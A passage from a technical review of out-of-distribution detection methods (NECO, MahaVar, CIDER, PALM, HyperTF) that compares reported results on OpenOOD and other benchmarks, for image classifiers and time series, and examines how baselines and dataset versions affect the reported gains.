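On ImageNet with a ViT-B/16, NECO had an FPR95 of 27.5%, compared with 33.1% for the largest logit alone and 31.0% for the Mahalanobis score. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 on SVHN was 54.4%, compared with 85.6% for MSP. When CIFAR-10 was the OOD set, NECO did slightly worse than MSP, at 85.7% compared with 83.1%.

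This weakness on a near-OOD set is understandable, because the property concerns only the mean of the OOD features. If half the features leaned toward a class and half away from it, their mean could be perpendicular to that class even though no single feature was. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) similarly objects to methods that require OOD features to be perpendicular to the classes, arguing that near-OOD images can lie between class directions, inside the class subspace.

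BootOOD therefore separates inputs by feature length. It mixes the features of two images from different classes and trains the network to place the mixtures closer to the centre of the ID data than real ID features. However, mixing itself shortens features. The midpoint between two unit vectors 96 degrees apart has a length of only 0.67, and the features of a real near-OOD image may not be similarly short. Scores that normalise the features would also discard much of this signal.

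MahaVar, a detector by Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, uses the distances to all the class means. A typical ID image is close to one mean and about equally far from the others, so its distances vary a lot. If $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ after normalising the features, the score is

$$S_{\text{MahaVar}}(\mathbf{x}) = -\min_c d_c + \alpha\operatorname{Var}_c(d_c).$$

Distances of 1, 10, 10 and 10 have a variance of 15.2, while distances of 6, 8, 9 and 9 have a variance of 1.5. Averaged over three networks, adding the variance lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ from 70.3% to 68.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 47.4% to 44.7% on ImageNet. Variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.9% on ImageNet, so it works better as a correction to the nearest distance than as a score by itself.

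MahaVar and NECO measure nearly the same thing when the class means form a perfect simplex. Suppose the means $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ have length $R$ and add up to zero, and replace the Mahalanobis distance with the ordinary squared distance. For a feature vector $\mathbf{z}$ of length one,

$$\operatorname{Var}_c\|\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol\mu_c\|^2 = \frac{4}{C}\sum_c(\mathbf{z}^\top\boldsymbol\mu_c)^2 = \frac{4R^2}{C-1}\|P\mathbf{z}\|^2,$$

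where $P$ projects onto the class subspace. The variance is then the square of the NECO ratio, up to a constant. Both terms detect inputs that point out of the class subspace, and the nearest distance detects those that lie between classes. An input whose features land exactly on a class mean would escape all of them.

The connection also suggests that the variance should help more when the feature space has enough dimensions to hold a simplex of the classes. The 1,000 ImageNet classes need 999 dimensions. Kim and Yoon found AUROC gains of about 1.2 points for ResNet-50 and Swin-B, which have more feature dimensions than classes, but only 0.3 points for ViT-B, which has 768 dimensions.

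### Do the two sides measure the same thing?

The studies changed different parts of the geometry, often at different layers.

| Study | What changed | Layer | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | Feature length and speed of collapse | Penultimate | Better |
| Harun and colleagues | Spread within classes and angles between them | Added projector | Usually better |
| Ray | Spread within classes | Last features before the classifier | Slightly worse, one run |
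| Wu and colleagues | Spread within classes and direction of outliers | Penultimate | Better with the separation loss, best with both |
| *Domain Feature Collapse* | Training on a single domain, which can remove dimensions | Penultimate | Worse out of domain |
| *Beyond the Class Subspace* | Dimensions restored outside the class subspace | Penultimate | Better |
| *NECO* and *MahaVar* | The score only | Penultimate | Better |

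The strongest evidence of harm involves embeddings that lost dimensions, and none of it comes from adding a compactness loss. The evidence of benefit involves tighter classes in networks trained on varied images. These networks have to keep many features to separate their classes, so both findings can be true. None of these studies changed only the angles between class centres, so they provide little evidence about dispersion.

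Whether these results apply to CIDER and PALM depends on which layer is scored. Detectors usually score the penultimate features, which can remain much looser than the projected embeddings. In the VGG17 experiments, the encoder's features were much looser than the projector's, and detection worked better on the projector's output. These experiments therefore don't show that tightening the projected embeddings improves a distance score computed on the layer before the projection head.

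The form of the loss also affects how tight the clusters become. CenterLoss and the cluster loss keep pulling an image's embedding until it reaches its class centre. CIDER's compactness loss almost stops pulling once the correct class is clearly the nearest, and its classes on CIFAR-10 stayed far from full collapse. SupCon carries more risk of collapse in theory, since its loss is lowest when each class is a single point.

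### Losses that keep some variation

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, add a spread term to SupCon that contrasts images within the same class. With SupCon's notation, where $P(i)$ contains the other views from the anchor's class and $j(i)$ is the other view of the same image, the term is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{z}_i^\top\mathbf{z}_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in P(i)}\exp(\mathbf{z}_i^\top\mathbf{z}_a/\tau)}.$$

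Chen and colleagues spread out each class with a loss that keeps the two views of an image together while pushing other images of the class away. They argue that spread alone is not enough, because swapping two images within a class leaves the amount of spread unchanged, so well-spread embeddings could still place similar images far apart. They therefore also use data augmentation or an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, to make the positions meaningful. They aimed to improve transfer and robustness, so their results do not show whether the spread helps OOD detection.

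The later analysis by Lee and colleagues suggests that more spread within classes need not reduce the dispersion between them. However, wider classes can still make a detector accept more OOD inputs.

Harun and colleagues avoid this conflict by encouraging spread in the encoder and collapse in the projector. For a batch of $N$ normalised encoder features, their spread loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\neq n}\|\bar{\mathbf{z}}_n-\bar{\mathbf{z}}_i\|.$$

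A loss term in the encoder can push each image away from its nearest neighbour, whatever that neighbour's class. Adding this term to VGG17 lowered the FPR95 measured after the projector from 67.5% to 65.1%, so the extra variation in the encoder did no harm there. A similar term could be added to CIDER's encoder while its compactness loss still acts on the projected embeddings.

However, a general spread loss does not control which features the network keeps. In the X-ray example, the network could satisfy it by spreading images according to the patient's position while ignoring colour. Using several prototypes per class has the same limitation, because the prototypes represent variation among the training images. Teacher-guided training is more selective, since DINOv2 learned from images that vary in colour and texture. Combining the residual loss from teacher-guided training with CIDER's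 compactness loss would test whether tight classes in the projection space and varied features in the penultimate layer work better together than either does alone.

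## Do the reported gains hold on shared benchmarks?

Most of the results for CIDER, DHE and PALM come from the papers that introduced them, and each paper chose its own settings and baselines. Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 recent papers on OOD detection and a closely related task, and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some researchers had also tuned their methods on the OOD images they later used for testing. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues released OpenOOD v1.5, which tests about 40 methods under common rules.

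### How OpenOOD v1.5 tests a detector

The benchmark has four versions, one for each ID dataset. ImageNet-1K is the usual ImageNet training set with all 1,000 classes.

| ID data | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |
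| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-50 |

Besides removing overlapping images and leaving out resized LSUN, Zhang and colleagues set aside validation images for choosing settings such as $k$ in the KNN score. For the CIFAR versions, these are 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the test. The Tiny ImageNet images may slightly favour near-OOD detection, since one of the near-OOD sets also comes from Tiny ImageNet. For CIDER's main CIFAR-100 result, by contrast, Ming and colleagues tried several update factors and used the test sets themselves to choose the best one to report.

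Zhang and colleagues train each network three times and report the mean and standard deviation, except on ImageNet-1K, where they use one network per method. Their main measure is AUROC, averaged separately over the near and far sets.

### CIDER compared with an ordinary classifier

In the table below, MSP and KNN both score the same classifier, trained with cross-entropy (CE) loss. CIDER's default detector also uses the KNN score, so the comparison between KNN and CIDER mostly reflects the difference in training. All values are AUROC from 2023.

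| ID data | Near: MSP | Near: KNN | Near: CIDER | Far: MSP | Far: KNN | Far: CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 90.64% | 90.71% | 90.73% | 92.96% | 94.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 80.18% | 73.10% | 77.76% | 82.40% | 80.49% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 81.57% | 80.58% | 90.13% | 93.16% | 90.66% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02% | 71.10% | 68.97% | 85.23% | 90.18% | 92.18% |

CIDER matches or beats both baselines, MSP and KNN, only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its near-OOD AUROC is 7 points below both, and its score varied by only 0.39 points between runs, so chance cannot explain the difference. On the far-OOD sets, it beats MSP but not KNN. The main CIFAR-100 table in the CIDER paper does not include KNN on an ordinary classifier, so it could not have shown that CIDER does worse than this baseline.

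The ImageNet results are less clear. On ImageNet-200, CIDER scores lower than KNN on near-OOD detection, but the gap is smaller than the variation in CIDER's AUROC between runs, which was about 1.7 points. On ImageNet-1K, CIDER is about two points better than KNN on the far-OOD sets and two points worse on the near-OOD sets.

LogitNorm, which only divides the logits by their length during training, did better than CIDER on both the near (92.33%) and far (96.74%) sets for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, it scored 74.62% on the near sets, much better than CIDER, and 91.54% on the far sets, slightly worse than CIDER.

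NPOS, which trains on synthetic outliers, had a near-OOD AUROC of 78.35% on CIFAR-100, five points above CIDER but below the ordinary classifier. Its far-OOD AUROC of 82.29% was almost the same as KNN's. CSI's far-OOD AUROC was much lower, at 66.31%, but its network also classified only 61.60% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 77.25% for the ordinary classifier.

On ImageNet-1K, changing the score helped more than changing the training. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer of an ordinary classifier and simplifies the rest, reached 78.17% on near sets and 95.74% on far sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated training methods may need larger networks or longer training to do well at this scale.

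### Inputs close to the training classes

Ming and colleagues argue for dispersion with the example of a fox shown to a network trained on cats and dogs. The fox is a near-OOD input, so if their argument is right, CIDER should help most with near-OOD inputs, but the CIFAR-100 results show the opposite.

One possible reason for CIDER's deficit is its KNN score, which Park and colleagues consider weak in the gaps between classes. Comparing KNN with MSP on the same ordinary classifier tests this explanation. On ImageNet-1K, KNN's near-OOD AUROC is 4.9 points below MSP's, so the choice of score could account for most of CIDER's 7-point deficit against MSP. On CIFAR-100, the two scores perform equally well, so CIDER's deficit there must come from its training.

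Training that pulls each image toward a single class prototype may discard details that distinguish an unfamiliar animal from a familiar one. With 100 classes, wider separation also offers little benefit. Both explanations are plausible, but the benchmark does not test them separately.

The weakness isn't specific to OpenOOD's smaller network. Lu and colleagues (2024) also found it in ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set.

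| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MSP | 76.30% |
| KNN+ | 75.91% |
| SSD+ | 73.70% |
| CIDER | 73.30% |
| PALM | 72.28% |
| Energy score | 70.50% |

None of the contrastive methods did better than MSP. The energy score, which uses an ordinary classifier, also did poorly, so poor performance on this task is not limited to contrastive training.

Near-OOD detection can improve a lot when the training outliers resemble the test images. Outlier Exposure reached an AUROC of 88.30% on the near sets for CIFAR-100, but its training outliers came from ImageNet classes and resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets. On the far sets, where the test images were less similar to the outliers, its AUROC was 81.41%, lower than KNN's.

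### Why CIDER looked better in its own paper

The CIDER paper's baselines were weaker than OpenOOD's. Ming and colleagues report that CIDER classified CIFAR-100 images 0.76 points more accurately than their ordinary ResNet-34, which implies that the ResNet-34 reached about 74.6%. OpenOOD's ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller network, reached 77.25%. It was trained with five times as much weight decay and a smoother learning-rate schedule. More accurate classifiers often detect OOD inputs better, so part of CIDER's original lead over MSP probably came from how the baseline was trained.

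The choice of test sets and measure also mattered. Ming and colleagues tested on SVHN, Places365, Textures, LSUN and iSUN, but only the first three are in OpenOOD. The averages below are based on the results in their paper.

| Method | AUROC, three shared sets | AUROC, all five | FPR95, three shared sets | FPR95, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD+ | 86.8% | 85.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |
| KNN+ | 86.2% | 86.1% | 59.0% | 60.2% |
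| CIDER | 86.3% | 87.7% | 48.9% | 46.9% |

Even in the CIDER paper's own results, CIDER has almost no AUROC advantage over KNN+ on the shared sets. LSUN accounts for nearly all of its 1.5-point lead on the full suite. CIDER's FPR95 is still about 10 points lower on the shared sets, so OpenOOD's focus on AUROC obscures this advantage.

OpenOOD's far-OOD average includes MNIST as well as the three shared sets. If CIDER matched its original results on those three, its average of 80.49% would imply an AUROC of about 63% on MNIST. MNIST could explain much of the drop, or the new network could have done worse on several sets.

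Differences in training may also have contributed. Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 for 500 epochs, while Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18. OpenOOD's standard is 100 epochs, but Zhang and colleagues followed each method's official settings whenever possible, so they may have trained CIDER for longer. They do not report CIDER's classification accuracy because its official code did not include that evaluation, so it is hard to tell whether their CIDER network was as good as the original.

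A poorly trained copy of CIDER is unlikely to fully explain its near-OOD deficit against an ordinary classifier. In Kasarla and colleagues' 2025 test of the released model, the deficit was still 3 points, instead of 7.

### Which version of LSUN?

CIDER's largest gain is on LSUN, which detection researchers use in both cropped and resized versions. OpenOOD leaves out the resized version, so it matters whether Ming and colleagues used that one. Dadalto, in *Dataset Card for LSUN (c) for OOD Detection*, credits a version labelled "(c)" to Liang, Li and Srikant, who also made the resized set.

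Ming and colleagues call their set simply "LSUN", but their CIFAR-10 results suggest, though only indirectly, that it was the cropped version. With the Mahalanobis score on an ordinary classifier, the FPR95 was 67.73% on LSUN and 6.02% on iSUN. Both sets contain scenes, so one would expect more similar results if the LSUN images had been shrunk like those in iSUN.

The version of LSUN may also have changed between papers. For MSP and the energy score on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues report the same FPR95 as the CIDER paper on every OOD set except LSUN, where they report 23.45% for the energy score and the CIDER paper reports 10.19%.

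The LSUN result depends heavily on how researchers prepare the images, even if CIDER's were cropped and free of resizing artefacts. Lu and colleagues also tested on LSUN-F, which contains LSUN scenes resized by a method meant to avoid these artefacts. The table shows FPR95 for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Method | LSUN | LSUN-F |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.47% | 88.24% |
| SSD+ | 79.39% | 83.36% |
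| KNN+ | 48.99% | 84.96% |
| CIDER | 30.24% | 90.94% |
| PALM | 9.86% | 77.15% |

CIDER's FPR95 is 53 points lower than MSP's on LSUN but nearly 3 points higher on LSUN-F. PALM is still the best of the five on LSUN-F, but its lead over MSP shrinks from 74 points on LSUN to 11. The LSUN-F figures are also close to CIDER's FPR95 of about 80% on Places365, another set of scenes. CIDER therefore seems to have learned to reject the original LSUN images by some property other than their scene content.

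### How baselines change between papers

Papers also report different results for CIDER on the same five OOD sets. The table shows its averages on CIFAR-100 with the KNN score.

| Source | Year | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues, main result | 2022 | 46.89% | 87.67% |
| Ming and colleagues, three runs | 2022 | 46.45% ± 2.01 | 87.60% ± 1.03 |
| Lu and colleagues | 2024 | 40.85% | 89.34% |
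| Zou and colleagues | 2025 | 48.89% | 87.39% |

The FPR95 values differ by up to 8 points, but the AUROC values by only about 2. Zou and colleagues' value is within the normal variation between runs. The 40.85% value is almost three standard deviations below the original mean, so variation between runs alone probably does not explain it, although three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation.

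Larger changes on individual datasets also partly cancel out in the average. CIDER's FPR95 in Lu and colleagues' comparison is 26 points lower than in the original main result on iSUN and 11 points lower on SVHN, but 14 points higher on LSUN.

These differences matter when a new method's reported gain is a few points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points.

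PALM's 12.8-point lead over CIDER is far larger than that. Lu and colleagues calculated it from the best published CIDER figure, and comparing three-run averages gives a lead of 15.1 points. DHE's 5.4-point lead over CIDER is less certain, because DHE's FPR95 of 43.52% is worse than the CIDER value that Lu and colleagues report.

The same problem affects comparisons with PALM, such as APEX's lead over a reproduced PALM model that did worse than the original.

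Results for older baselines have also changed. KNN+ was 7 points better than SSD+ in the CIDER paper, which suggested that KNN suits SupCon features better than the Mahalanobis score does. But in 2025, Zou and colleagues found almost no difference between the two.

Lu and colleagues measured training times of 24 seconds per epoch for CIDER and 19 for SupCon, a much smaller gap than Zou and colleagues found. DHE's speed advantage over CIDER may therefore depend mostly on how efficiently researchers implement CIDER's prototype updates.

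### PALM on OpenOOD

Lu and colleagues also tested PALM on the CIFAR versions of OpenOOD in 2024. On CIFAR-10, PALM had an AUROC of 92.96% on the near-OOD sets and 98.09% on the far-OOD sets. Both values are higher than those of CIDER and KNN and slightly higher than those of LogitNorm, which they left out of their table.

The CIFAR-100 results are more mixed. PALM's far-OOD AUROC was 92.97%, more than 10 points above KNN's. Its near-OOD AUROC was 76.89%, better than CIDER's 73.10% but worse than MSP's 80.27%. Six of the ten other methods in the table, including NPOS and the energy score, did better than PALM on the near-OOD sets. This contradicts Lu and colleagues' statement that PALM outperforms the earlier methods on both datasets.

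PALM's large far-OOD lead may also reflect differences in training. The other methods' values match those Zhang and colleagues obtained with a ResNet-18, whereas Lu and colleagues normally train a ResNet-34 for 500 epochs on CIFAR-100. In their own ResNet-34 comparison, PALM's average AUROC on SVHN, Places365 and Textures was 3.8 points higher than CIDER's. The lead was 12.5 points on OpenOOD's far sets, which add only MNIST's handwritten digits to these three. MNIST alone could explain the increase only if PALM beat CIDER by about 38 points on it.

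## Does the approach carry over to pretrained models and other data?

Most of the evidence for CIDER, DHE and PALM comes from small networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Many applications start from a large pretrained model whose features already have some structure, so a special loss is worth the effort only if it improves on that structure.

### Detection with features from pretrained models

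*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* compares 22 public vision transformers on the five OOD sets of OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark. The models include DINOv2, several families trained with class labels, and CLIP models, which were first trained to match images with captions. None was trained with a loss like CIDER's.

The study uses the ordinary Mahalanobis score and a relative version. If $d_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$ and $d_0$ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training images, the relative version measures

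$$\min_c d_c(\mathbf{z}) - d_0(\mathbf{z}).$$

The subtraction cancels deviations that make an image equally unusual for every class. The table shows the average FPR95 for some of the models. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

| Model | Labels used in training | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 45.7% | 44.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 53.2% | 39.8% |
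| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| EVA-02, base size | None | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| EVA-02, base size | ImageNet-21K | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02, base size | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| DINOv2, base size | None | 33.8% | 41.4% |

With the ordinary score, FPR95 ranges from 25.3% to 56.5%, a spread of 31 points. That is more than twice CIDER's 13-point lead over SupCon on CIFAR-100, although the two figures come from different data. Accuracy doesn't explain the spread. DeiT3-L, another large transformer, is more accurate than ViT-L/16 (85.7% compared with 83.6%), but its FPR95 is 11 points higher.

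Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K seems to help a lot with the ordinary Mahalanobis score, lowering the FPR95 of ViT-B/16 from 53.2% to 35.7%. With the relative score, the improvement is only 2 points, and EVA-02 does better without fine-tuning. Much of the apparent benefit therefore comes from making the features suit the ordinary Mahalanobis score. DINOv2 learned its features without labels, and only three of the other 21 models did better with this score.

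The pretraining data for some of these models may include OOD classes, since SSB-hard, one of the five OOD sets, takes its classes from ImageNet-21K. But pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the FPR95 of ViT-B/16 by 15 points on NINCO and only 8 on SSB-hard, so this overlap can't explain the whole improvement.

The absolute figures are less certain than the comparisons. Müller and Hein reported an average FPR95 of 25.7% for what appears to be the same ViT-B/16, 10 points lower than the figure here. Their accuracy was also higher, at 84.5% compared with 78.5% here, so the two studies may have prepared the images differently.

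### Two properties that track performance

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* also identifies two properties of the ID features that predict how well the Mahalanobis score will work, and both can be measured without OOD images.

One is the slope of the within-class spectrum. Let $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ be the variances of the features around their class means, along the principal directions. The study fits a straight line to their logarithms,

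$$\log\lambda_i \approx a + s\,i.$$

A slope of $s = -0.01$ means that each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before it, so the 500th has less than 1% of the variance of the first.

The other is the local intrinsic dimension $m$, the number of directions in which the features vary near a given image. In $m$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^m$. Doubling the radius then gives four times as many neighbours in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. If $r_j$ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

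$$m = -\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad k = 50.$$

If most of the 50 neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimated dimension is high.

Across the models, a lower product $m|s|$ goes with a lower FPR95. The study explains this through the spread of the ID scores. If $\boldsymbol\delta$ is the difference between an image's features and the class mean, and $p_i$ is the share of its squared length along direction $i$, then

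$$d = \|\boldsymbol\delta\|^2\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

Suppose the variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Two images at the same Euclidean distance from the mean can then differ by a factor of 100 in squared Mahalanobis distance, depending on which direction they deviate in. A steep spectrum allows such large differences between ID images, so the detector needs a lenient threshold to accept 95% of them.

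The slope also depends on network width, which complicates this explanation. If the variance falls by the same total factor in two networks, the one with more features has a gentler slope. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect model size, and some of the best models in the study were large.

### Normalising by a power of the length

Mahalanobis++ removes feature length completely, which helps most models but harms a few. Radially scaled normalisation allows intermediate choices by dividing the features by a power of their length:

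$$\phi_\beta(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{\mathbf{z}}{\|\mathbf{z}\|^\beta}.$$

The new length is $\|\mathbf{z}\|^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\beta = 1$ every vector has length one. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates differences in length, and a $\beta$ above 1 makes the longest vectors the shortest.

The table shows the effect on the earlier example of a familiar image P = (10, 1) and an unfamiliar image Q = (3, 3). It gives their distances from a typical class A image at (5, 0) after applying the same power to all three.

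| Power $\beta$ | Length of P | Length of Q | Distance of P | Distance of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.05 | 4.24 | 5.10 | 3.61 |
| 0.5 | 3.17 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

A power of 0.5 is enough to make P closer than Q while keeping some of P's extra length. If length helps identify ID images in a particular model, keeping some of it may be better than removing it entirely.

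The best power varied widely between models and OOD sets. To choose one without OOD images, the study computes $m|s|$ for powers from −2 to 2 and picks the most pronounced peak or trough inside that range. This is usually a peak, which is surprising because lower values of $m|s|$ went with better detection across models. According to the study, a pattern across models need not hold within one. The study also fitted a formula based on $m$, $s$ and the shape of the spectrum to the spread of the ID scores. Within a model, the median rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the measured spread was 0.54, so the theory behind the rule has only moderate support.

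Across 21 models, the average FPR95 was 40.4% without normalisation, 37.6% with full normalisation and 37.2% with the chosen power. Compared with full normalisation, the chosen power did better on 13 models, worse on six and equally well on two. It helped most on models that full normalisation made worse. On ViT-L/16, full normalisation raised the FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen power kept it at 25.3%. But on EVA-02-L, the chosen power gave 40.2%, worse than both no normalisation (37.0%) and full normalisation (37.8%).

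### Which scores suit which features

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked whether the geometry of a network's features determines which detection score works best. They compared 22 scores on vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights and on VGG-13, an older image network that they trained from scratch with three different losses. They repeated each training method five times. The in-distribution data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and Tiny ImageNet.

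They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. The OOD sets were SVHN, Textures, Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN, so even the near group contains sets that other studies call far. They used rank tests to find the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

| OOD group | Leading scores, VGG-13 | Leading scores, fine-tuned transformers |
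|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual scores, such as ViM |

CTM is a cosine score based on class means, and fDBD measures the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. Reconstruction and residual scores measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the space the training features normally occupy.

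Eight measures of neural collapse help explain the difference between the two kinds of network. One is NC1, six cover the lengths and angles of the class means and the classifier's weight vectors (NC2), and one measures how closely the weight vectors align with the class means (NC3). On NC3, where zero is perfect, VGG-13 scored 0.03 to 0.13 and the transformers 0.85 to 1.27. Detection scores based on class means and boundaries worked better on the more collapsed networks.

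This suggests that tight classes around prototypes, which CIDER and PALM aim for, should suit a cosine score. The study can't confirm this because it included neither supervised contrastive training nor the plain KNN score. Its support for Mahalanobis++ is also limited. Mahalanobis++ beat the ordinary Mahalanobis score in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of the transformer comparisons, but it was rarely among the leading scores. On ImageNet, however, it was the best score more often than any other.

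Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then trained a simple model to recommend scores for a new network from the eight collapse measures alone. They trained it on VGG-13, tested it on ResNet-18, and measured the performance gap between the best recommended score and the best of all 22. This gap was 55% to 80% smaller than when they always used CTM, the best fixed choice. But each recommendation contained about eight scores, and the best of eight has an advantage over a single score. Compared with random lists of the same length, the gap was 36% smaller for near and middle OOD sets and 65% smaller for far ones. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the recommendations did about as well as random lists, so the link between collapse and the best score does not yet give a general selection rule.

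### Fine-tuning with CIDER and PALM

Ming and colleagues tested further training of a pretrained model with a hyperspherical loss, which neither of these comparisons covers. They used CIDER to fine-tune an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100. They froze the first three of its four residual blocks and trained only the last block and the projection head for 10 epochs, with an initial learning rate of 0.01. They did the same with SupCon and scored both networks with KNN. CIDER did better than SupCon on all four OOD sets, which came from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

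This shows that CIDER can work without 500 epochs of training from scratch. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning improved detection, because the comparison has no KNN result for the original network. That network had also learned to distinguish ImageNet's other 900 classes, which probably gave it features that help recognise images outside the 100 chosen classes. A CIFAR network trained from scratch doesn't have this advantage.

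CIDER's lead over SupCon did not hold in the later PALM experiment on ImageNet-100, where SSD+, which trains with the SupCon loss, had a lower FPR95 than both CIDER and PALM. That experiment used a ResNet-50 and SSD+'s own Mahalanobis score, so the loss may not be the only reason for the different result. PALM updates its prototypes slowly, which might be a disadvantage when training lasts only 10 or 20 epochs and could explain its poor results in Li and Zhang's fine-tuning runs.

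Fine-tuning with a hyperspherical loss could also make a pretrained model worse at rejecting entirely different images, as CE fine-tuning did to DINOv2 in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A fair test would use the same detection score to compare the original model, a version fine-tuned with CE and a version fine-tuned with CIDER.

### Time series

*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) adapts the approach to time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heart recordings or motion sensor output. Its method, HyperTF, uses two encoders because two recordings can look similar over time but differ in their frequencies. One encoder receives the signal and the other receives the logarithm of its frequency spectrum.

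Each encoder has its own projection head and produces a unit-length embedding, $\mathbf{z}_t$ for time and $\mathbf{z}_f$ for frequency. Both embeddings share one set of class prototypes. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}(\mathbf{z}_t) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}(\mathbf{z}_f) + \big(1-\mathbf{z}_t^\top\mathbf{z}_f\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$ has the same formula as CIDER's compactness loss. The last term keeps the two embeddings of a recording close together. HyperTF learns its prototypes by gradient descent, which seems sensible because its batches contain only eight recordings. A moving average would often have no new examples of a class. The detector joins the two embeddings and applies a distance score to them, so it scores the same layer that the loss shapes.

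Lunardi and colleagues took 158 datasets from two public archives: UCR, which contains single signals, and UEA, which contains sets of signals recorded together. They used each dataset in turn as ID data and the others as OOD data. Near-OOD datasets contain the same type of signal as the ID data. The table shows the average FPR95.

| Method and score | UCR, near | UCR, far | UEA, near | UEA, far |
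|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN+ | 14.45% | 5.71% | 12.31% | 8.97% |
| SSD+ with Mahalanobis++ | 12.93% | 4.30% | 10.03% | 6.66% |
| HyperTF with KNN | 16.76% | 6.04% | 8.60% | 5.99% |
| HyperTF with Mahalanobis++ | 12.91% | 2.12% | 6.05% | 3.30% |

HyperTF clearly does better on UEA. On UCR, it matches SSD+ on near-OOD detection, and with the KNN score it does slightly worse than KNN+. CIDER's near-OOD FPR95 was 15.38% on UCR and 13.81% on UEA.

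The small batches may have put SupCon at a disadvantage. A batch of eight recordings gives 16 views, so with ten equally common classes, each anchor would have only about two positives, compared with about 101 in CIFAR-10 training. The SupCon networks also classified worse than an ordinary classifier on UCR, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 67.49% versus 78.99%.

An ablation on UEA shows which changes mattered. The table gives near-OOD FPR95.

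| Version | KNN | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CE loss | 20.71% | 11.22% |
| CE loss on cosines to prototypes | 11.64% | 9.05% |
| With two views and an input projection | 10.15% | 5.87% |
| With CIDER's dispersion loss | 12.46% | 6.54% |
| With the frequency encoder instead | 7.94% | 6.19% |

Moving to the sphere made the largest difference with the KNN score. Adding CIDER's dispersion loss made near-OOD detection slightly worse with both scores. The frequency encoder helped KNN but not Mahalanobis++ on the near-OOD sets, although it lowered the far-OOD FPR95 with Mahalanobis++ from 3.57% to 2.96%. These results support using normalised embeddings and prototypes for time series, but not separating the prototypes more widely.

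Lunardi and colleagues also tested a version that trains on outliers from other datasets. To keep the test fair, they trained on far outliers when testing near-OOD detection and on near outliers when testing far-OOD detection. On UEA, training on outliers lowered the near-OOD FPR95 from 6.05% to 4.94% but raised the far-OOD FPR95 from 3.30% to 4.21%. Mixing the outliers with ID recordings to make them more varied lowered the far-OOD FPR95 to 3.03%.

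### Classes of unequal size

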